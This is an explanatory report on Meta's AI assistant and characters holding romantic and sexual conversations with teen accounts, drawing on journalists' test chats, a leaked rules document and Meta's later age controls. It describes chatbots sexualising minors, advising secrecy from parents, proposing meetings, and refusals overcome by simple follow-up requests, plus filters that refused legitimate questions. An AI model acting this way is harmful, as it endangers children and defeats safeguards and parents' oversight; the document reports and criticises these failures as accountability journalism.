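# Reports of Meta's AI characters holding harmful conversations with minors, 2025 to January 2026

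## Meta's AI characters and how they work

Meta Platforms owns Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, and since 2023 it has been adding chatbots to them. These include a general assistant and AI characters, which have a name, a personality and a back story and talk with the user as a friend, a coach or a romantic partner might. Meta opened these products to users aged 13 and over. In 2025 journalists and a child-safety group reported that the chatbots would hold romantic, sexual or dangerous conversations with accounts that gave a teenager's age, and a leaked document showed that Meta's rules had permitted some of this. Meta changed the rules, promised new controls for parents, and then suspended teenagers' access to the characters.

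- September 2023: Meta launches its assistant, Meta AI, together with 28 characters.
- July 2024: Meta opens AI Studio, a tool with which members of the public can build characters.
- April 2025: Reporters describe hundreds of test conversations, some from accounts with a child's registered age, in The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025).
- 14 August 2025: Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reveals Meta's internal chatbot rules, the "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". A letter of protest from Senator Edward Markey's office follows.
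- 17 October 2025: The head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announce parental controls for AI characters.
- 23 January 2026: Meta announces a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to AI characters.
- 10 August 2026: Meta stops people from creating or editing characters in AI Studio. Existing characters stay active.
- October 2026: Parents gain a view of the topics, though not the text, of their children's chats in the Meta AI app, as reported by Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

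### The assistant, the voices and the characters

Meta announced Meta AI in *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) as a trial for users in the United States. Much like ChatGPT, it looks things up, drafts text, makes pictures and chats. A year later, Meta (2024) reported more than 400 million monthly users. They can open it from the search bar or a glowing circle in the corner of Meta's apps, or use its separate app. Meta AI has no fixed backstory, but it will play a character when a user asks, so it often appears in reports about AI characters. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal got both the assistant and the characters to engage in romantic role-play.

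In September 2024 Meta gave Meta AI a choice of voices, including those of Judi Dench, John Cena, Kristen Bell, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key. According to the Journal's sources, Meta paid up to seven figures for the rights to such voices and assured the celebrities that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The same assistant composes the answers whichever voice is used, so whether a celebrity's voice says something inappropriate depends on what the assistant generates.

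Meta itself created the 28 characters of 2023 and gave many of them a celebrity's face. Kendall Jenner, the model and television personality, appeared as "Billie", a "ride-or-die companion", and the YouTuber MrBeast appeared as "Zach", a teasing big brother. Meta deleted these personas within a year. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that the company kept one variant, "Big sis Billie", on Messenger, with the same opening line but a stylised picture of another woman in place of Jenner. An "Older bro Zach" also appears among the Meta-made characters in *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.

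Members of the public make most of the characters. Meta (2024) opened AI Studio in the United States, letting anyone there design a character and keep it private, share it with friends or offer it to everyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Instagram creators could also build an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages. By August 2025, Meta's platforms had thousands of chatbots. Users found them through the messaging features or on AI Studio's pages, and Meta recommended some as "popular". The Journal's reporters reviewed user-made companions that Meta had recommended this way and found that the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults.

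### A character in the message inbox

A teenager usually has to download an app to use a companion from a specialist company such as Character.AI, and a parent may notice that app on the phone. Meta's characters need no separate download. On Instagram, they appear among real accounts where users start direct messages, as Common Sense Media observed, and many parents do not realise they are there. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that people have learned to treat their direct messages as a personal space, so a chatbot there seems more human than it would elsewhere.

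The labels identifying Meta's characters as AI are easy to miss. Horwitz examined the Messenger chat of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with cognitive difficulties after a stroke, who suffered a fatal fall on his way to meet the character "Big sis Billie". The character appeared at the top of his inbox, just above his family and friends. It had a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal an authentic profile, and the letters "AI" in smaller type under its name. The chat opened with a notice that AI generates the messages, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. This case is evidence about the design of the inbox, but not about teenagers' conversations.

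### How the chatbot produces an answer

All these products run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It takes the conversation so far, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Meta built its 2023 assistant with technology from its Llama 2 model and AI Studio with Llama 3.1. It has since moved to Muse Spark, which Kahn (2026) covers in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

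A raw model of this kind has no built-in safeguards. If a conversation reads like a love scene, the most likely continuation is more of the love scene, and a user's message saying "I am 13" becomes another detail in the story. Something similar happened in the Journal's tests, where Meta AI routinely worked the test user's age into the role-play instead of stopping.

Safety training is supposed to change that. Developers train the model further on examples of good and bad answers, so that a refusal becomes the more likely continuation in some situations. Meta (2023) described fine-tuning its models to fit safety guidelines and red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts try to provoke bad answers to find weaknesses. Meta defined what counted as a bad answer in its Content Risk Standards, which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the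 chatbots.

This training can therefore fail a minor in two ways. If the rules permit romantic talk with a child, even flawless training will produce a model that allows it. If the rules forbid it, the model may still do it, because training only makes a bad answer less likely. Meta seems to have had both problems. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that the passages permitting romantic role-play with children were erroneous and that Meta had removed them, and he conceded that the company had enforced its prohibitions inconsistently. An employee had already warned in an internal note, which the Journal quoted, that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts even after a tester gave an age of 13.

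Creators define a character's persona in writing. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) explains how to fill in a description (who the character is), instructions (how it behaves) and example responses (sample dialogue for it to imitate), followed by a welcome message and some suggested openers. One sample instruction describes "a corny dad who uses lots of puns". In chatbots of this type, the model usually receives such text together with the user's messages and responds in character, without any retraining. A character therefore takes little work to build, but part of the safety work falls to the creator, who can list topics for the character to refuse, or can write a flirtatious persona whose instructions conflict with the model's safety training.

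Meta required a character to pass review before its creator could share it with close friends or with everyone, but a character set to "Only Me" did not need to be published. The review appears to have been lax, since the approved characters the Journal's reporters found included one that presented itself as a 12-year-old boy and agreed to date a man. The handbook lists long-term memory as a default feature, so a character can carry personal details from one conversation into the next. Remembering a favourite basketball team is harmless, but Common Sense Media's testers, who posed as teenagers, found that Meta AI had stored extreme weight-loss goals and kept bringing them up.

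Filters are a further layer of software that checks the user's message or the model's reply and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. Common Sense Media urged Meta to replace "keyword-based filtering" with systems that take account of context. When its testers described a teacher grooming a pupil without using explicit language, the AI did not advise telling a trusted adult, yet it refused legitimate questions about friendship and growing up. The group tested from outside Meta, so it could only infer how the filters work, though these errors fit its inference well.

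The account's registered age can affect each of these steps. Meta can use it to give a 15-year-old a stricter assistant or a shorter list of characters, but only if it has built a stricter version. In January 2025, when the Journal's reporters began testing, Meta AI would engage in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts even though they were registered to 13-year-olds. Meta created a separate version of Meta AI for teen accounts only after the reporters presented their findings. That version refused to go beyond kissing.

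### Teen Accounts and the false birth date

Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) announced the Teen Account, the company's general system for treating minors differently. Users under 18 get one automatically. The account is private by default, only people the teen follows or is already connected to can send messages, the strictest setting for sensitive content applies, and notifications are muted between 10 pm and 7 am. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings. Meta's *Facebook and Messenger Teen Accounts* (2025) describes the system's extension to those two apps. The original protections dealt with other people, posts and time, and none concerned chatbots.

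Meta's restrictions for teens all depend on the birth date that the user enters. A 14-year-old who signs up as a 20-year-old gets an adult account and the adult chatbots, and Meta continued to allow romantic role-play for adults after it restricted teen accounts. The only remaining safeguard is how the model responds if the child mentions being 14. In the Journal's last tests before publication, Meta AI often continued such conversations even when the user claimed to be a minor. Titania Jordan of Bark Technologies, a child-safety company, told Good Morning America that entering a fake age on Instagram was still "incredibly easy" and that the restrictions did nothing for children who had done so.

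Meta at first tried to stop teenagers from switching to an account with an adult birth date by asking them for proof of age. It dropped this measure in March 2025, saying that it had not worked as well as hoped and had locked out some parents who shared a device with their children. Meta replaced it with age prediction, based on an "adult classifier" that Meta (2022) had described earlier. This model uses signals such as when someone created the account and how they interact with other profiles and content to estimate whether they are an adult. It relies on the tendency of people of the same age to behave alike online.

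Instagram began using these predictions to override adult birth dates only in 2025, with tests starting in the United States in April and in Britain, Canada and Australia in September, according to Instagram's *Working with Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025). People the system misjudges can change their settings back, and the announcement mentions no check on who uses that option. Someone who tries to change a registered birthday from under 18 to over 18, however, must show an ID or pass a facial age estimate. Meta extended the practice to Facebook in the United States and Instagram in the European Union and Brazil only in May 2026, according to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026).

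In January 2026 Mosseri and Wang promised that the pause would cover suspected teenagers worldwide, including those who claimed to be adults, but Meta was then moving suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts in only four countries. Meta may have applied its age predictions more widely to AI characters than to Teen Accounts. If it did not, teenagers in most of the world could still have reached the characters by giving a false birth date. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* criticizes Meta for launching the 2026 checks without accuracy figures, which leaves outsiders little basis for judging the predictions. The same article cites a finding by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that 54% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used social media there did so through a parent's or carer's account. The age registered on such an account can be correct for the adult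 but not for the child using it.

Outsiders have several kinds of evidence about how the chatbots behaved with minors, and each is useful for a different question. A reporter who poses as a 14-year-old can establish that a harmful conversation could happen, but not that it is common. Meta's internal rules, which Reuters obtained, can show whether the company permitted such conversations. Common Sense Media's testers worked through a standard plan of sensitive topics, so their results come closer to showing how often the safeguards failed, at least under test. Individual cases and surveys of teenagers can show whom the chatbots actually reached. The internal messages that came out in court can show who at Meta knew of the danger and when.

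## Journalists' test conversations with accounts posing as minors

The best-known evidence about Meta's chatbots comes from adults who posed as children. The Wall Street Journal had learned that staff in several Meta departments were uneasy about the chatbots' capacity for sexual role-play and thought the company was failing to keep minors away from it. To check, the newspaper held hundreds of test conversations over several months. Jeff Horwitz, who then worked there, wrote up the results. *Incident 1040* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the first tests to January 2025 and the article to 26 April.

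The reporters varied the scenario, the user's supposed age and the chatbot. They tested Meta AI, in its default voice and in celebrity voices, and a wide range of user-created characters. Some accounts had a 13-year-old's birth date on record, while in other conversations the tester claimed to be a minor in the chat. The reporters also posed as adults and talked to characters that were presented as children.

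Those conversations with childlike characters raise a different problem from the rest. A company that knows a user is a minor can prevent a sexual chatbot from exposing that child to the material by closing the product to them. An age check doesn't help when an adult talks to a chatbot that plays a minor, and there may be no real child involved. The fear in that case is that the chatbot encourages an interest in abusing real children, or gives someone practice at it. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from 27 other states complained about both problems in a letter to Meta about the findings, and asked separate questions about each.

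### Minors talking to sexual chatbots

In the tests, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester also gave an age and school grade at the start of the conversation. Some of its replies included plans for hiding the relationship from the user's parents.

The Journal reported that conversations with both Meta AI and the user-created characters escalated quickly. They might start with an imagined walk on a beach and move on to kissing and declarations of desire. If the user showed interest in continuing, the chatbot would narrate sexual acts.

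The evidence about registered teen accounts is stronger for Meta AI than for the user-created characters. The newspaper's sources said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved a plan in late 2024 to bar registered teen accounts from characters made by other users. It is unclear from the article when the bar took effect. Three days after the article was published, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported the outlet's own test, in which AI Studio showed an error message to several accounts with birth dates that put the user under 18. Adult accounts could still open it.

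As a safeguard, Meta AI often refused prompts that could lead to explicit material, or tried to redirect an underage user to something innocent, such as building a snowman. The reporters found that they could regularly overcome this with a simple follow-up request. A likely explanation is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, which may already contain a good deal of romance by the time the model refuses. A refusal does not prevent the next reply from resuming the story. Software that ended the conversation or blocked the account from role-play would not have this weakness.

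In one test with the voice of John Cena, the wrestler and actor, the user asked what would happen if a police officer walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The reply described Cena's arrest for statutory rape, the end of his contract and the loss of his sponsors. The Journal took this as a sign that the bots were aware that the behaviour was wrong and illegal. "Aware" may overstate what a program that predicts text can do, and the tester's question had largely prompted the police scene. But the reply shows that the model could identify the act as a crime when a user raised the subject, so a lack of information about the law cannot explain why it failed to refuse.

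In the last days before publication, Meta AI also played a track coach in a romantic relationship with a middle-school pupil. Its reply included a warning to be careful, but as part of the coach's dialogue.

Parents were unlikely to know about this. Meta's guide to generative AI for parents described the tools as "available to everyone" and said there were guidelines on what a model may produce, but it did not mention companionship or romantic role-play.

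### Celebrity voices and Disney's protest

The celebrity voices were no safer than the default one, although Meta had assured the actors that their voices would not be used in sexually explicit conversations. A tester who identified as a 14-year-old girl got a graphic sexual scenario in Cena's voice after the assistant asked whether she was ready to go on. Asking her was not a real safeguard, because a 14-year-old's agreement does not make such a conversation acceptable.

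When asked, the chatbots also spoke about romantic encounters as characters the actors had played, including Princess Anna, whom Kristen Bell voices in the Disney film *Frozen*. Disney told the Journal that it had never authorised Meta to put its characters in inappropriate scenarios and never would, and that it had demanded that Meta immediately stop "this harmful misuse of our intellectual property". Disney also said it was disturbed that the content "may have been accessible" to Meta's users, particularly minors. The article does not give the supposed age of the users in the *Frozen* conversations. A spokesman for Bell declined to comment, and representatives of Cena and Judi Dench did not reply.

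### Adults talking to chatbots that play minors

Fast Company, an American business magazine, first reported this problem in February 2025. According to Zafar's *Meta Thought It Was Okay For Its AI Chatbot To Tell Kids*, the magazine described characters on Instagram, made by users with AI Studio, that resembled children and would hold romantic conversations. One, called "Ageless Love", told the user it was 15. Meta declined to comment on why its tool could produce such characters. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* summarized the same finding, writing that Instagram's bots could become "hyper-sexual" when they appeared as children. Fast Company's report concerned the characters' stated ages, so it is little evidence of whether real teenagers were using them.

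Besides the supposed 12-year-old boy that agreed to date a man, the Journal's reporters tested a character that presented itself as a schoolgirl and tried to steer the conversation toward sexual submission to an authority figure. According to the letter from the South Carolina Attorney General and the other states, the tester in that conversation posed as a middle school principal. The newspaper gave Meta transcripts in February, but the schoolgirl character was still available in April.

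In another conversation, a reporter in Oakland, California, chatted with a character that called itself a high school junior. The character said it was from Oakland too and suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. The reporter then said he was 43 and asked the character to direct the story. It produced a romantic encounter in its bedroom, followed by a scene in which it defended the relationship to its parents. Because the reporter had let the chatbot direct the story, it is hard to argue that he forced this plot on it.

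After Meta learned of the findings, some of the characters that had claimed to be minors began calling themselves "ageless", but they sometimes still indicated in conversation that they were minors. The new label was unlikely to help much, since Fast Company's 15-year-old character already had "Ageless" in its name. Meta also continued to allow adult accounts to have romantic role-play with characters that described themselves as high-school age. The Journal noted that this seemed out of line with some of Meta's large competitors, including the free services of Google's Gemini and OpenAI.

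After moving to Reuters, Horwitz tested characters that imitated celebrities, most of them adults, over several weeks in the summer of 2025. By then he had followed Meta's chatbots for most of a year. KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reprints the results. Meta had let users publish chatbots of child celebrities, including a 16-year-old film actor. When asked for a picture of the actor at the beach, that chatbot generated a lifelike shirtless image and added a comment on his looks. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* records an award for their reporting on Meta's readiness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation.

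The test user in this case was an adult, so the result is not about minors using chatbots, but the picture showed the likeness of a real underage actor. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company's tools should not have produced any pictures of child celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity bots shortly before the story appeared, and Stone would not comment on the removals.

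### Meta's objection and the replies to it

Meta called the April tests manipulative and said they did not represent how most people use AI companions. Its spokesman called the use the reporters described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and said Meta had taken further measures against people who want to "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things* that Meta did not deny that the chatbots had behaved this way. Meta also changed its products after seeing the findings, which would be odd if it thought the transcripts were false.

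The objection is both that these results took great effort to get and that hardly anybody uses the chatbots this way.

The claim about effort looks weak because it conflicts with the employee's internal note about violations within a few prompts. The Journal, which compared its method to red-teaming, also reported that its findings matched many of the conclusions of Meta's own safety staff. The public knows of the note and the staff's views through the Journal, which also ran the tests, so this support is not fully independent. But Meta could have disputed the note, and in its published reply it attacked the testing instead.

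Other evidence suggests that the chatbots often brought up romance themselves. One character that Meta had recommended as popular opened with a joke about being "friends with benefits". In the week AI Studio launched in 2024, a Business Insider reporter browsed the characters on Instagram and found several labelled as girlfriends or boyfriends, two of which asked for a date. These conversations were with adults, and asking for a date is much milder than explicit role-play, but they make it less plausible that a user needs hours of manipulation to reach a romantic conversation.

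Results varied by character. One student spent months trying to make Instagram characters break their rules. In a column for a student newspaper, *How Dr. Strange Entered My DMs*, the student describes a "Dark Demon", supposedly evil itself, that would not admit to anything remotely immoral.

It also matters that the users doing the manipulating would be teenagers. Teenagers test limits, and some will certainly try to get sexual material out of a chatbot that offers romance, so a product open to 13-year-olds has to withstand such attempts. If the user is an adult, a company can reasonably argue that the user pushed for the content, but that defence is much less reasonable when the safeguard exists to protect the user from that content.

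Meta's claim about frequency is harder to judge. Sources told the Journal that people mainly used the personas for "companionship", often with romantic overtones, although Meta's product staff had tried to interest users in holiday planning and history homework. KSL reported that characters made by one Meta employee, including a flirtatious Taylor Swift and a dominatrix, had logged more than 10 million interactions with users. Stone said the employee had made them for product testing. Romance with a Meta chatbot was therefore plainly not a fringe activity. Neither piece of evidence includes the users' ages, though, so nearly all of them may have been adults.

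Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users* says that most people may never think of using the chatbots as the testers did, but that some probably do, given the booming market for AI sexbots. Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Common Sense Media, said this was "not a theoretical problem", because children were already using such chatbots on a massive scale. His testimony answers the word "hypothetical" as it applies to general use, but does not establish how many of those children had sexual conversations with Meta's products. Meta has the logs and could presumably have estimated the number, but its statements in the newspaper contain no figures.

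The complaint about manipulation looked even weaker a year later. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026), drawing on a WIRED investigation, reported that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had set up dummy accounts with ages under 18. The contractors used the accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without the knowledge of the companies behind them. One round, which ended in August 2025, included more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. At least 239 involved sex or romance, and hundreds of others dealt with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Many were written as if by a child in crisis.

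Meta defended this as "a responsible, industry-standard practice" for making sure that chatbots are safe and suitable for the user's age. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told WIRED that a long project with accounts disguised as children fell outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. Either way, Meta can hardly claim that posing as a teenager and asking for forbidden content is an illegitimate way to test a chatbot. It can still argue that the answers are not typical of what ordinary users experience.

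### How far a selected transcript goes

One genuine transcript of Meta AI holding a sexual conversation with an account registered to a 13-year-old is enough to show that Meta's safeguards at that time allowed it, however unusual the conversation was. It was also not a single accident, because the reporters got similar behaviour from Meta AI, its celebrity voices and many user-created characters.

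The Journal's reporting does not show how common the behaviour was, because a rate would require counting the conversations that went well along with those that went badly. The Journal described "hundreds" of conversations and barriers that it could "regularly" overcome, but did not publish how many conversations turned sexual or how that figure differed between registered minors and adults. The reporters also chose which excerpts to print and left out the more explicit parts. This is normal for a newspaper, and nobody has shown that the excerpts are misleading, but readers cannot tell from them whether a given prompt produced the behaviour one time in two or one time in fifty.

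Even a complete count would only give the failure rate for these testers, who had to look for the problem. Most teenagers who open Meta AI probably want something else. Estimating the failure rate in real use would require knowing how many teenagers start such conversations and how far they take them.

Even if such conversations were rare, they could still involve many people, so a company with an audience as large as Meta's cannot dismiss them just by calling them fringe. In their letter, the South Carolina Attorney General and the other states put Meta AI's audience at nearly a billion people a month. If one user in 100,000 had a conversation like those in the tests, that would be about 10,000 people a month. That rate is hypothetical, and nobody outside Meta knows how many of the users are minors.

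Tests that find no failure are weaker evidence than tests that find one. If a chatbot fails in one conversation out of a thousand, a reporter who holds 300 conversations with it has about a three in four chance of seeing no failure. The model also picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a refusal one day and a sexual reply the next. Meta changed the product while reporters were testing it, so the January results describe Meta AI only as it was that month. A few conversations without a failure after Meta's changes would not have been enough to show that the changes worked.

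No children took part in the tests, so the tests cannot show how such conversations affect them. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how children relate to technology, told the Journal it was too early to say much about how the bots might help or harm child development. She thought giving young people unlimited access was risky at best. At the time, rigorous studies of young users and AI personas were probably at least a year away.

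A transcript also doesn't show whether the chatbot was breaking Meta's rules or following them. The newspaper's sources said Meta had deliberately exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. If so, some of what the reporters found was a feature for adults that Meta had failed to keep from children.

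## The internal rules that permitted romantic talk with children

On 14 August 2025, less than four months after the Journal's article, Reuters published Horwitz's account of a leaked document that had set out some of Meta's rules, the "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reprints the account. The document is more than 200 pages long and covers Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to its text, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

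One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Other rules allowed chatbots to argue on request that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with quartz crystals.

A rule applies to every conversation of the same type, not just the one recorded in a transcript. Willison (2025), a software developer, called documents like this some of the best documentation of how such systems are likely to behave, and wished that AI companies would be more open about them. However, a rule that permits a conversation doesn't show how many children had one.

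### How a rule reaches the chatbot

The document explains its rules largely through examples. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz described an entry that contains a message a user might send, a reply listed as acceptable, and a sentence explaining why. Some entries also show an unacceptable reply for comparison.

Contractors consult these examples when they judge the model's output. Suppose a contractor has to grade a chatbot's reply to a 15-year-old who has started a romantic scene. Even a 200-page document can't cover every conversation, so the contractor reasons from the closest example. If the document lists a romantic reply to a high school pupil as acceptable, the contractor will probably accept this one too. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it works with contractors to improve the quality of its training data, and using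 human reviewers this way is common in the industry.

The grades are then used in training. In a common method, developers collect many graded replies, train a second program to predict the grade a person would give, and adjust the chatbot to make replies with good predicted grades more likely. Suppose a model responds romantically to the 15-year-old 60% of the time and changes the subject the other 40%. If contractors mark the romantic replies unacceptable, training pushes the 60% down towards zero. If they mark both kinds acceptable, safety training doesn't discourage the romantic replies, so the model keeps giving them.

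According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz told Hendrix that the grade covers replies that may be a little unfortunate but that Meta would not adjust the model to prevent. The rule permitted romantic talk with children, but nothing in the published passages instructed a chatbot to start a romance with a child. Gizmodo's headline, *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids*, goes too far in implying such an instruction.

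But the caveat offers little comfort, because companies train chatbots for more than safety. Once a romantic reply counts as acceptable, whatever else the company rewards in training will decide whether the chatbot gives it. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing use of the chatbots. Two of them said Zuckerberg had complained to managers in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. If their account is right, the rest of the training was likely to favour the romantic reply over changing the subject.

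Rules like these can also affect what a company's testers report. In a public letter, Senator Edward Markey asked whether Meta's red teams had access to the document. If they used it as their standard, a tester who posed as a 14-year-old and got a chatbot to talk romantically would have had no violation to report.

### What the rules allowed and where they stopped

The passages on children covered users who had said they were children. In an example reported by Gizmodo, a user who claims to be in high school addresses the chatbot as a lover and asks about their plans for the night. The reply listed as acceptable in the rules narrated physical intimacy and stopped before any sexual act. In another example, which Horwitz described to Hendrix, a user who says they are eight invites the chatbot to comment on their body, and the reply listed as acceptable praised it at length. The explanation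 given in the rules was that a chatbot may describe a child in terms that show the child is attractive.

Both messages included the user's age or school, so the contractor and the model both had information that the user was supposed to be a child. Better age checks would not have helped, because the rules allowed the reply even when the chatbot had been given the child's age.

eWeek reported that the rules barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play and from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

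The published passages gave a 14-year-old less protection than a 12-year-old. A chatbot could hold a romantic conversation with either of them but could not narrate sex. The ban on describing a child as sexually desirable, however, covered only children under 13, so read literally, it left room for such a description of a 14-year-old. Reuters printed only extracts, and another page may have closed this gap. Stone also told Reuters that Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualises children, and he mentioned no age limit, but a contractor who looked up this rule would have found the under-13 limit.

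Thirteen is a strange age for the dividing line because it is also Meta's minimum age. The stricter rule therefore protected children who should not have had accounts, while teenagers who were allowed accounts got the looser one. The minimum age follows American privacy law, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. That law has little to do with sexual content, and federal law on sexual images of minors covers everyone under 18. Meta's staff may simply have reused a familiar number.

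Markey objected that the document repeatedly gave examples of conversations with children even though Meta bars them from its platforms. This objection seems misplaced, because some children get in anyway and a company needs a rule for how its chatbot should respond to an eight-year-old. The problem with the example was the reply that Meta's rule allowed.

In the Journal's tests, the explicit scenes with accounts registered to 13-year-olds went beyond what the published rules allowed, but the kissing and declarations of desire that came before them did not. The version of Meta AI that the company later made for teen accounts roughly matched these rules, refusing to go beyond kissing. Meta has not disclosed when it adopted the rules, so they may not have applied during all of the tests.

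Gizmodo called the ban on describing sexual acts a bit of an improvement over the earlier reports of explicit conversations with underage users. But this compares a rule with actual behaviour, and the ban may already have been in force when those conversations took place. The ban was also hard for a language model to follow, because it allowed a romantic scene to build up and then required a refusal when the model is least likely to refuse. Forbidding the romance from the start would have been safer for the child and easier to train.

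### Was it an error?

After Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. He added that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised content about children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors.

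In Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, a Meta spokesperson described the passages as erroneous notes added to an underlying policy document. This could be true if Meta had a sound general policy and somebody writing examples for contractors got it wrong. The approvals would then prove less than they seem to, because a lawyer or ethicist who signed off on 200 pages may not have read every example, or somebody could have added the notes after the approval.

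The wording makes a simple slip hard to believe. The phrase about romantic or sensual conversations was a general rule, illustrated by an example. The example with the eight-year-old came with a reason for accepting the reply. The limits on sexual acts and on descriptions of under-13s show that somebody had thought about how far a chatbot should go with a child and had chosen a point short of sex. Staff could still have made an error of judgement that their superiors would have overruled. This is close to what Meta told Horwitz, which was that senior policy staff had never intended to authorise such conversations.

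Other evidence suggests that the rule matched Meta's general approach. The Journal's sources had already described a deliberate exemption for romantic role-play. People familiar with the training told Horwitz that Meta treated romantic overtures as a feature of its chatbots, which were open to users from the age of 13. None of them is quoted as saying that Zuckerberg or another executive specifically approved romance with children. But letting the chatbots flirt with users in general would produce much the same result unless Meta made an exception for minors.

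Stone said in August that the policy prohibited *sexualised* role-play with minors. That description did not cover romantic role-play that stays short of sex, which the document's rule permitted. The passage could therefore contradict what Stone said about the conversations without clearly contradicting the policy he cited. When the revised guidelines leaked later, Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* paraphrased Stone as saying that Meta's policy banned "sexualized or romantic roleplay" involving minors, which covers both kinds.

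Later in August, Meta acknowledged that its chatbots had been allowed to talk with teenagers about romance, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*. The earlier policy had allowed these topics where Meta considered the conversation appropriate, according to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025). The acknowledgement shows that Meta had no general ban on talking about romance with teenagers. It does not settle whether the company meant to let a chatbot play a child's lover, because talking about romance can also mean advising a 16-year-old on a first date.

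Stone's other admission, that Meta had enforced its prohibition inconsistently, is more useful because it implies that the company's chatbots had held such conversations with minors. It also casts doubt on the claim that the passages were a mere error on paper. Horwitz called the document operational, meaning that Meta was using it to train the model. If so, contractors who accepted a romantic reply to a child were following the rule they had been given, which may explain some of the inconsistency Stone described.

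Earlier versions of the document could show whether the passages were there when the approvers signed. The day after the Reuters article, the Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and final version in a letter to Meta, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025). He also demanded records of who had decided to change the rules, when and why, and asked how long the rules had been in effect. Dawn (2025) reported that Meta declined to comment on the letter. Fox News later wrote that Meta had missed Hawley's first deadline, which it blamed on a technical issue, and had begun to hand over documents.

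It would have made little difference to a child in one of these conversations whether an executive chose the rule or a careless drafter wrote it. The model learns from graded examples, so a better policy elsewhere in the company has no effect on it unless someone uses that policy to grade examples. Whether the passages were a mistake matters more for how much to trust Meta's process. If they were, several departments either missed them or had no chance to review them, and the company found them only when a reporter asked.

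Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the updated document. Romantic role-play with adults remained acceptable, so teenagers who had given a false adult birth date could still engage in it. The document also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Horwitz reported this in connection with the retiree's death, but a lonely 14-year-old might also believe such a claim.

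### Hosting speech and producing it

Evelyn Douek, who studies social media companies' rules for user posts at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that chatbots raise a different question. A company produces what its chatbot writes, whereas a platform that lets a user post the same troubling material is hosting another person's speech. Douek was puzzled that Meta would allow some of the material in its rules, such as the passage on race, according to Stanford Law School's summary, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

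Douek thought there were no legal answers yet. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it was unsettled how far that protection extends to text that a company's own model generates. She said there was a clear moral and technical difference between hosting users' posts and generating text.

Meta's rules were sometimes stricter for its own system than for its users. Horwitz gave Hendrix the example of a sexualised fan picture of Taylor Swift. He was fairly sure a user could post one, but Meta AI was not allowed to generate it. With children, the rules were looser for the chatbot. Horwitz was confident that Meta would not allow a human user to speak to a child in the way the document accepted from a chatbot. It is hard to think of a good reason for this. A chatbot's words are arguably less dangerous than a predator's because it cannot meet a child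 or abuse one physically, but they may still teach the child that an adult who talks this way is behaving normally.

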